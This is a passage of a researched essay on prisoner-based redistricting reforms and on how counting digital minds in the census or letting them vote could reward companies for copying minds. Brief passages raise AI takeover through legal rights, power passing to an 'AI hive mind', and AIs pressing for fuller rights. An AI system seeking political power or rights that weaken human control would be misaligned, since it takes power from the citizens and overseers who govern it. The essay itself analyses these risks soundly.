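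The Census Bureau still proposes to count prisoners at the prison in 2030, so states that want a different count will have to adjust the figures themselves. Montana has since made its commission's decision permanent by law. Pennsylvania and Rhode Island had not done so by February 2026, so their next commissions may have to decide again. The other 34 states have no statewide rule for counting prisoners at their home addresses when drawing legislative districts.

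The politics of these reforms suggest that many legislators did not much value the extra population. In Maryland, the bill's sponsor was one of the main beneficiaries of the old count, and said "it is just a fair way to count". In Montana, the commission supported the change unanimously and paid for it with travel money it had not spent during the pandemic. In New York, the losses fell mostly on one party. The New York State Senate's *Prisoner-adjusted Senate/Assembly districts (UPDATED)* reproduces a news report that rural upstate Republicans lost the most population under the new count and that only one Democratic senator lost a significant number.

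### Elections after New York's reform

Williamson and King (2022), in *Redistricting and Incarceration*, conducted what they believe is the first systematic study of how a reform of this kind affected elections. They analysed 2,125 races for New York's legislature between 2002 and 2020. Before the reform, prisoners made up as much as 7 percent of some districts. Afterwards, they made up no more than 0.75 percent of any Senate district and no more than 1.35 percent of any Assembly district.

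They found that districts with a higher share of prisoners in their counted population leaned Republican before the reform and Democratic after it, and concluded that the old count had put Democrats at a disadvantage. But the reform changed the meaning of a high share from a district containing a prison to many prisoners having come from there, and most districts of the second kind were in Democratic cities. The link between prisoners and party would therefore have reversed even if every voter had stayed in the same district and voted the same way.

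Their other results did not match their expectations. The reform had no significant effect on the number of uncontested races, and winning margins grew instead of shrinking. They did not study votes on punishment, prison closures or the number of prisoners, so their work cannot show whether legislators changed their behaviour after losing the credit.

### Prison closures in New York

New York was closing prisons by 2011, within a year or so of passing its law, as one would expect if the old count had given senators a reason to keep them full. But the number of prisoners had already been falling for years. It fell by about a sixth, from 71,466 in the 2000 census to about 60,000 by 2010, while legislators could still expect to have prisoners counted in their districts.

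Several other causes contributed. The New York Times' *Full-Employment Prisons* (2001) reported that crime was falling and that prison towns had begun to worry about layoffs. The legislature changed the drug laws in 2004, 2005 and 2009, and the 2009 reform gave judges more control over sentences. After the 2008 financial crisis, the state also needed to save money.

The timing of the 2009 drug reform is evidence that legislators were not strongly concerned about the count. The reform came only a year before a census, when legislators who wanted large prison populations had the most reason to wait. Many senators with prisons in their districts did oppose it, but they could not stop it. Democrats had won control of the Senate in the 2008 elections, which probably helped both the drug reform and the 2010 counting law to pass. The two changes may therefore have had a common cause, so the new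 count may not have caused the prison closures.

Other states closed prisons in the same period without changing how they counted prisoners. Kansas and Michigan were closing prisons by 2011 and still have no statewide rule for counting prisoners at their home addresses. California was also closing prisons, about a decade before it first drew districts using home addresses. Tight budgets were evidently enough to close prisons even where legislators' districts would lose population.

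Darrel Aubertine, a New York state senator with several prisons in his upstate district, led a rally against closing one of them and also objected to counting prisoners at their home addresses. His objection to the new count suggests that he valued the population the prisoners added to his district. His opposition to the closure adds little to that evidence, since any senator with a prison would have wanted to save the jobs.

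### A comparison that would isolate the credit

No published study seems to have separated the effect of the count on legislators' votes from the effect of prison jobs. Researchers could now use the reforms to do this. They could compare changes in votes on sentencing and prison closures between legislators with prisons in their districts in states that changed the count and similar legislators in states that did not. The comparison would need to start when legislators learned that the count would change, because the incentive would weaken then, several years before the first election on a new map.

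Montana, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island would be especially useful because commissions made the change there. Where a legislature passed the reform itself, its members may already have been turning against long sentences, and their later votes might reflect that instead of the loss of the credit.

The study should also give most weight to places where the old count made a large difference. Prisoners were at most a few percent of any New York Senate district, so even a real effect there might be too small to detect. Some lower-house districts are much smaller. Kajstura and Wessler found that after the 2020 census, prisoners made up 49.5 percent of one New Hampshire House district and 18.4 percent of one in West Virginia. If legislators in such districts vote no differently on punishment from legislators in neighbouring districts with similar numbers of prison workers, the credit is unlikely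 to matter much anywhere.

Prisons near a district boundary offer another way to separate the two motives. The legislator whose district contains the prison gets the prisoners in the population count, while many of the guards may live and vote in the neighboring district. If the count matters more to legislators than jobs do, the one with the prison should fight harder than the neighboring legislator to keep it full.

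## Digital minds as a counted population

Planters who wanted more slaves depended on slave ships and births, and a town that wanted more prisoners depended on courts to convict more people. The owner of a digital mind would need only enough hardware to run another copy. A credit for each one counted that was too small to make a planter buy more slaves could therefore be enough to make a company run more copies.

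No one has yet shown that a digital mind exists. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. The article also cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate put the odds of an AI having any kind of inner experience within ten years at between 25 and 30 percent. Arguments about counting digital minds are therefore forecasts, as the warnings about slave imports were in 1787.

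### Voting-clones

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom make the best-known version of the argument in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They start from the fact that anyone with the hardware can copy software exactly and quickly. Digital minds could therefore multiply exponentially as long as their work paid for more hardware, and growth that would take humans centuries could take a fraction of a lifetime. If the minds had the same moral status as humans, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to political power in proportion to their numbers. The minds could soon form an enormous majority and control welfare payments and property law.

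Shulman and Bostrom then ask what would happen if humans could duplicate themselves. They expect that societies would change their constitutions so that elections did not depend on who could afford "the largest number of voting-clones". If people would accept such a rule for humans, they argue, a similar rule for digital minds may be acceptable too. The comparison with humans matters to them because they think a being's moral status should not depend on what it is made of or how it came to exist. On their argument, the reason for treating digital minds differently would be that they can multiply easily.

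Bostrom and Shulman later made a stronger claim in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). They wrote that once someone can "mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause", society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the making of such minds. They added that a government might limit the political power of illegally made copies, even if these had the same moral status as other minds, partly to reduce the incentive to make them. So they expect people to make minds to gain political power, though they offer all these propositions tentatively.

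By 2026 the worry was common. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) warns that if AI systems could vote, one company could create a huge bloc of digital voters, because the systems are so easy to copy. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2026) expects that AIs with the vote would quickly outweigh all human voters. These writers point to a possible incentive, much as Gouverneur Morris did in Philadelphia, but they have no example of anyone acting on it.

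Shulman and Bostrom do, however, suggest a political reason for making digital minds. They propose protecting humans, once machines outnumber them, by creating a "supermajority of high-welfare digital minds" that would want to uphold the arrangement. Leonidas Spratt had wanted more slaves partly for their political effect. Shulman and Bostrom's purpose is far more benign, but their proposal shows that people with good intentions could also want to enlarge a population for its political weight.

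### One vote for a thousand copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest, as one possible constitutional change, that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. Suppose a woman makes 999 copies of herself. If each copy gets a vote, the group has 1,000 votes. If they share her vote instead, each of the thousand has one-thousandth of it, and the group's total stays at one.

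| Rule | Votes before copying | Votes with 999 copies | Votes with 999,999 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Three-fifths of a vote per copy | 1 | 600.4 | 600,000.4 |
| Creator and copies share one vote | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle row applies the American three-fifths ratio of 1787 to copies, which reduces the reward for making each copy but does not remove it. Someone who wanted three more votes would have to make five copies instead of three. That is little protection if copies are very cheap to make. Under sharing, another copy adds nothing to the group's voting power, however little it costs.

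The rule would be hard on the copies. None of them chose to be one of a thousand, and after twenty years of different experiences they might disagree about most political questions. The woman would also lose almost all of her own vote, and the 999 copies could outvote her if they came to disagree with her.

It matters that the creator bears the loss, because if copies shared the original's vote, an opponent could secretly copy someone a million times and leave that person with almost no vote.

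A company has no vote to share, so if it built a thousand minds, a strict version of the rule would leave them with no votes. A legislature that thought this unfair could give the minds votes of their own, but then the company would again benefit from making more of them.

### Minds that count but cannot vote

Counting slaves and prisoners, who could not vote, gave other people more political power. A law could treat digital minds the same way. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can separate and grant individually. On that view, a government could count digital minds towards legislative seats without letting them vote, or protect them from harm without counting them.

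Minds in this position would bring the same credit whatever their opinions, so the voters around them would gain even if the minds detested their owner. After the 2020 census the average House district had about 761,000 people. Suppose a state created a much larger version of Anamosa's Ward 2 by drawing such a district around a data centre that held 700,000 counted minds. The other 61,000 residents would choose the representative, and each would have about twelve times the weight of a resident in an ordinary district.

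The credit can work as an incentive only if it goes to whoever decides the number of minds, and here it would go to 61,000 neighbours of the data centre. The company might still benefit indirectly, because it would have fewer voters to win over, and many of them would already depend on it if it was the main local employer. But this gain would be uncertain, and a rival with more money to spend in the district could take it away.

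A state government would have a clearer interest, since it could gain a seat for the whole state. It could offer a company cheap land, electricity or tax relief to house its minds there, as towns did to attract prisons. But the company might not need to create any minds to accept. Bostrom and Shulman think a digital mind could survive a move between computers, so a company could transfer its existing minds to whichever state offered the most. The receiving state's count would rise and another state's would fall, as happens when prisoners change facilities.

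Officials would first have to decide where a digital mind lives. The usual-residence rule counts people where they sleep most of the time. A mind that runs on computers in three states during the same day has no such place. If the law used the owner's address instead, minds could add to the count of a state with no data centres.

### Minds that vote as their makers want

A digital mind that could vote and agreed with its maker would support its maker directly. The company would both decide how many such minds to create and receive the benefit, unlike a slave buyer or a prison town. American slavery and prisons offer no close precedent, because enslaved people and prisoners could not vote where they were counted.

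The secret ballot makes it hard to buy human votes because the buyer cannot check how anyone voted. It would be a weaker obstacle to a company that made its own voters. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copies can form a population with identical motives, and that the behaviour of some would provide plenty of data for predicting the behaviour of the rest. A company could put one copy through a mock election a thousand times before making any more, and would then have a good idea how the others would vote without seeing a ballot.

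The company's gain would depend on the minds' loyalty, however. If 60 percent of them voted as the company wanted and 40 percent voted the other way, 1,000 minds would give the company's side a net gain of only 200 votes. Each net vote would cost five times as much as with perfect loyalty. If the minds split evenly, the company would gain nothing. AI Frontiers also raises the possibility that power would pass to an "AI hive mind" instead of the company.

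Companies may also have commercial reasons to avoid building minds with strong political views. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines an AI called Emma, whose mental make-up is similar to an adult human's. Her maker, OpenMind, does not let her develop or express political opinions, to avoid angering any of its users. The same concern would apply to a company that sold minds to customers of every party, but not to an organisation that made them only for elections.

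Digital minds could also start voting for their maker's side much sooner than children could for their parents'. Shulman and Bostrom expect that new digital minds could be psychologically mature from the start. If the law still made them wait eighteen years to vote, their maker would have to pay for their upkeep through at least four presidential elections first. This would greatly weaken the incentive to create them, but legislators could not justify the wait by calling them immature.

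### An illustration of what a seat could pay for

Suppose, for illustration, that a company would pay $100 million for one more friendly seat in the House for the ten years until the next census. If it could gain the seat by creating 761,000 counted minds, the seat would be worth about $131 per mind. Creating the minds for the seat alone would be profitable if each cost less than that over its whole existence.

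Holding prisoners costs far more than this. Arizona's contract with the prison company CoreCivic comes to about $31,000 per prisoner per year if every place is filled. At that rate, the $131 would pay to hold one prisoner for a day and a half, and holding 761,000 prisoners would cost $23.6 billion a year.

How cheap a digital mind would have to be depends on how long it must run in order to count.

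| How long each mind must run | Highest upkeep the seat would cover, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Ten years | $13 |
| One year | $131 |
| One month | About $1,600 |
| One day | About $48,000 |

These figures leave out the cost of creating the minds. In the last row, where a mind has to exist only on census day, the company could afford to run it at a higher yearly rate than Arizona pays to hold a prisoner. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could lead owners to delete digital minds often and replace them with newer ones, so short lives might be normal anyway. The usual-residence rule would not exclude a mind that had existed for a single day, because it would have spent most of that day wherever the company ran it.

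Nobody knows what a digital mind would cost to run. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to one. If a digital mind's total upkeep were likewise 1/120 of a prisoner's, it would cost about $259 a year. Running it for ten years would cost much more than its share of the seat was worth, but running it for six months would cost slightly less than that.

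The company could also run the minds slowly. Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost of speeding up a mind to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, at least at first. If slowing a mind down cut its cost in the same proportion, the $259 mind would cost $13 a year at a twentieth of normal speed, cheap enough to keep for the full decade. A company that wanted labour would have no use for such slow workers, so large numbers of slow or idle minds shortly before a census would be good evidence that someone had made them for the count.

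The value of the seat is the weakest assumption. One vote in a House of 435 rarely decides anything, and the new member might not support the company. Hoel notes that companies can already spend money to influence elections. If $10 million in campaign spending would achieve as much as the extra seat, the company should pay no more than that for the seat, or about $13 per mind.

Small additions could sometimes be worth far more per person. After the 2020 census, New York lost a House seat that it would have kept with 89 more residents. If the seat was worth $100 million, each of those residents would have been worth $1.1 million. The state could not have known in advance how many more it needed, because the threshold depended on every other state's count.

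Adding a very large number of digital minds to a state's count could shift many House seats to it. A state of 10 million people had about 13 of the 435 seats after 2020. With 100 million counted digital minds as well, it would have had about 111. Creating and running the minds at $10 each would have cost $1 billion, or roughly $10 million per extra seat. A cargo of 200 people in the 1790s added 0.4 percent of a seat.

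Other states would lose those 98 seats, and they could respond by attracting or creating minds too. If every state doubled its counted population, each would return to its original number of seats, but the country would contain 331 million digital minds that existed because of the count. A seat would then require 1.52 million people and minds, so competition would reduce the credit for each new mind from $131 to about $66 but would not eliminate it.

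Payments based on population could be a stronger incentive than seats. Buckeye reportedly expected $600 a year for each inmate in its prison, about 46 times the $13 that a counted mind would earn in this illustration. Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar problem with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. If fast-growing populations of digital minds had the same claim to it as humans, they could soon exhaust the government's budget. If owners could keep the payments to their digital minds, they would be rewarded for each added mind much as Virginia's headright rewarded colonists, but in cash instead of land.

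### Minds that companies would make anyway

Planters bought slaves for their labour, and the extra seats gained by counting them seem to have had little effect on how many they bought. Companies may likewise create digital minds to do work, in which case any representation gained by counting those minds would be a bonus rather than the motive. *“Rights for robots” and the AI slavery fantasy* attributes the AI boom mainly to a sales pitch that persuades bosses to replace workers with software. Bostrom and Shulman describe how demand for obedient workers could lead one unusually compliant mind to copy itself into an "enormous exploited underclass". Such copying would be profitable even if it brought no electoral advantage.

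This objection is probably right about the first digital minds, which would be expensive and would have to earn enough to cover their cost, but it is weaker once minds become cheap. Shulman and Bostrom think production could continue until the wages of digital minds fell to the cost of running one more. Another mind's labour would then bring its owner no profit, so even a small credit could make the mind worth creating.

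The size of the effect would depend on the cost of upkeep. Suppose the credit was worth $13 a year to the owner for each mind, and a mind cost $1,000 a year to run. The owner would create minds until the last one earned $987 a year, which probably would not be many more than without the credit. Most of the minds would exist for their labour, and the credit would be close to a windfall. If upkeep was only $20 a year, the owner would continue until the last mind earned $7. The credit would then cover about two-thirds of the cost of each extra mind, and it could lead to a much larger population.

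A planter could not respond to a credit in this way, because buying more slaves drove up their price and births took a generation to add workers. But digital minds would need electricity and computer chips, and if these became scarce, a credit might raise the price of hardware more than the number of minds.

### Copies that might count as one

Governments might count identical copies as one person. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that "one person, one vote" assumes that persons are separate and easy to count. An AI system that can copy itself at will and then merge with its copies may not consist of any definite number of persons.

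A company remains the same legal actor while its staff and shareholders change. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a similar legal person called an A-corp, which would act in its own name although it consisted of many short-lived AI instances. The proposal deals with responsibility for what AI agents do. If a government applied the same idea to seats or votes, a million copies in one A-corp would count no more than a single copy, so their owner would gain no political weight by making more.

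But counting copies as one person could be unjust. Bostrom and Shulman hold that, other things being equal, running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once. If they are right, a thousand suffering copies matter far more than one, and a government that recorded them as one person could badly underestimate their interests. It might count them separately for their protection and as one for elections, but the minds' advocates would probably object to the electoral count.

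A maker could also avoid the rule by slightly varying the minds' memories, tastes or names until they no longer qualified as copies. The law would have to specify how different two minds must be to count separately, and a maker who wanted the credit would add just enough variety to meet the standard.

Officials would have trouble checking a count of digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could create, imprison or mistreat minds unseen inside private computers, and they suggest that society would need some way to inspect the hardware. A census would need similar inspections. Without them, a company could report a million minds and run none, as Virginians claimed land for people who did not exist. Companies would then have an incentive to file false reports rather than create more minds.

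### The law in 2026

No American law counts digital minds or lets them vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that, by default, digital people would have no legally protected rights. It favours giving them some rights, such as the right to hold property, but warns that other rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power.

Legislators in twelve states have introduced bills to rule out personhood for AI since 2022, according to AI Frontiers. Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Tennessee's law excludes AI from its definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". It passed the state senate by 26 votes to 6 and the house by 93 to 2 (AI Law Wiki, *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*, 2026), and Governor Bill Lee then signed it (AI Law Wiki, *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed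 April 2026*, 2026).

Other states have considered similar measures. Oklahoma's house passed a bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. Missouri's *HB 1769* would also bar them from marrying. Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a Kentucky bill in September (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The Regulatory Review criticises the laws and bills it examined because none would expire or require a scientific review. The Nonhuman Rights Project challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was still pending in June.

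These laws would not necessarily prevent a state from gaining House seats for its digital minds. The Fourteenth Amendment, which replaced the three-fifths rule in 1868, bases seats on "the whole number of persons in each State". Congress and the federal courts would decide whether digital minds were persons for that purpose. If so, Utah could gain seats for minds to which its own law gave no rights, much as the slave states gained seats for enslaved people before the Civil War.

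Legal personhood would not automatically get a digital mind into the census either. Corporations are legal persons, but the census does not count them as residents. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that the states with laws against AI personhood have also declared embryos to be people, and the census counts nobody before birth. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, distinguishes "thin" personhood, which lets a company own property and make contracts, from the "thick" kind that gives human citizens political rights. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, report that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run alone. Such a company would have thin personhood and add nothing to Delaware's population. Hoel fears that AIs would use these limited rights to press for full ones.

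The public so far shows little support for AI rights. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 percent of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, while 11 percent said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Opinion may change if people come to believe that digital minds exist. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median expert forecast was that 30 percent of citizens would then support giving such minds civil rights beyond basic protection from harm.

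Counting digital minds might not require much public sympathy, though. The Constitutional Convention counted slaves because Southern delegates wanted the seats, and few of its members proposed to give slaves any rights. States with many data centres could seek a similar bargain. But they would have less leverage, because the Southern states could threaten to stay out of the new union, and a state today has no comparable threat. Every state that expected to lose seats would have reason to oppose the change.

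AI companies have already used arguments about rights to try to avoid liability. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, describe how Character.AI, sued by a mother over her son's suicide, told a federal court that its chatbot's words were speech its users had a right to receive. It also argued that it offered a service instead of a product. The judge accepted neither argument. In another suit, OpenAI made a free-speech argument in the same document that described ChatGPT as coming "as is", with no promise of accuracy. But neither company asked for its chatbots to count towards anything.

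### Objections to the comparison with slavery

Some critics reject comparisons between AI systems and people the law has oppressed. One campaign group has likened bans on AI personhood to laws that denied women the vote. Brakel answers that such comparisons present "corporate risk management as civil rights advocacy". Brakel sees the history of personhood mainly as one of societies recognising the humanity of people they had excluded, and thinks companies could exploit that history to escape responsibility for their products.

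*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticises Bostrom and Shulman on different grounds, arguing that ideas such as consent and exploitation come from a world of humans and other animals, which evolved drives that make them resent servitude. The makers of a digital mind would choose its drives, so it might want nothing more than to serve them. One of the two men replied that reasoning by analogy probably works poorly here, but that reasoning from first principles might be just as prone to error.

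The objection about drives affects the moral comparison more than the comparison of incentives. A contented mind would add as much to a count as a miserable one. If a company could control its minds' wishes and trusted them never to rebel, its incentive to add more could even be stronger, because it would not have the fear of revolt that helped keep Southern ports closed to slave imports in the 1790s.

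If digital minds had interests like those of humans, leaving them out of politics could be a serious wrong. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* describes Emma's position as wrongful disenfranchisement, because she has no say over the laws and economic arrangements she lives under. Counting her without letting her vote would give more power to her neighbours, who might want to keep her as she is. Giving her a full vote would let OpenMind gain political support by making more Emmas, if it could influence how they voted.

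Shulman and Bostrom mention reproduction quotas, which would let Emma vote without giving OpenMind an unlimited supply of voters. If the law allowed only a thousand Emmas, OpenMind could gain at most a thousand votes, however little another copy cost. OpenMind would then have a reason to seek a larger quota, and the legislators who set quotas might owe their seats to existing Emmas' votes.
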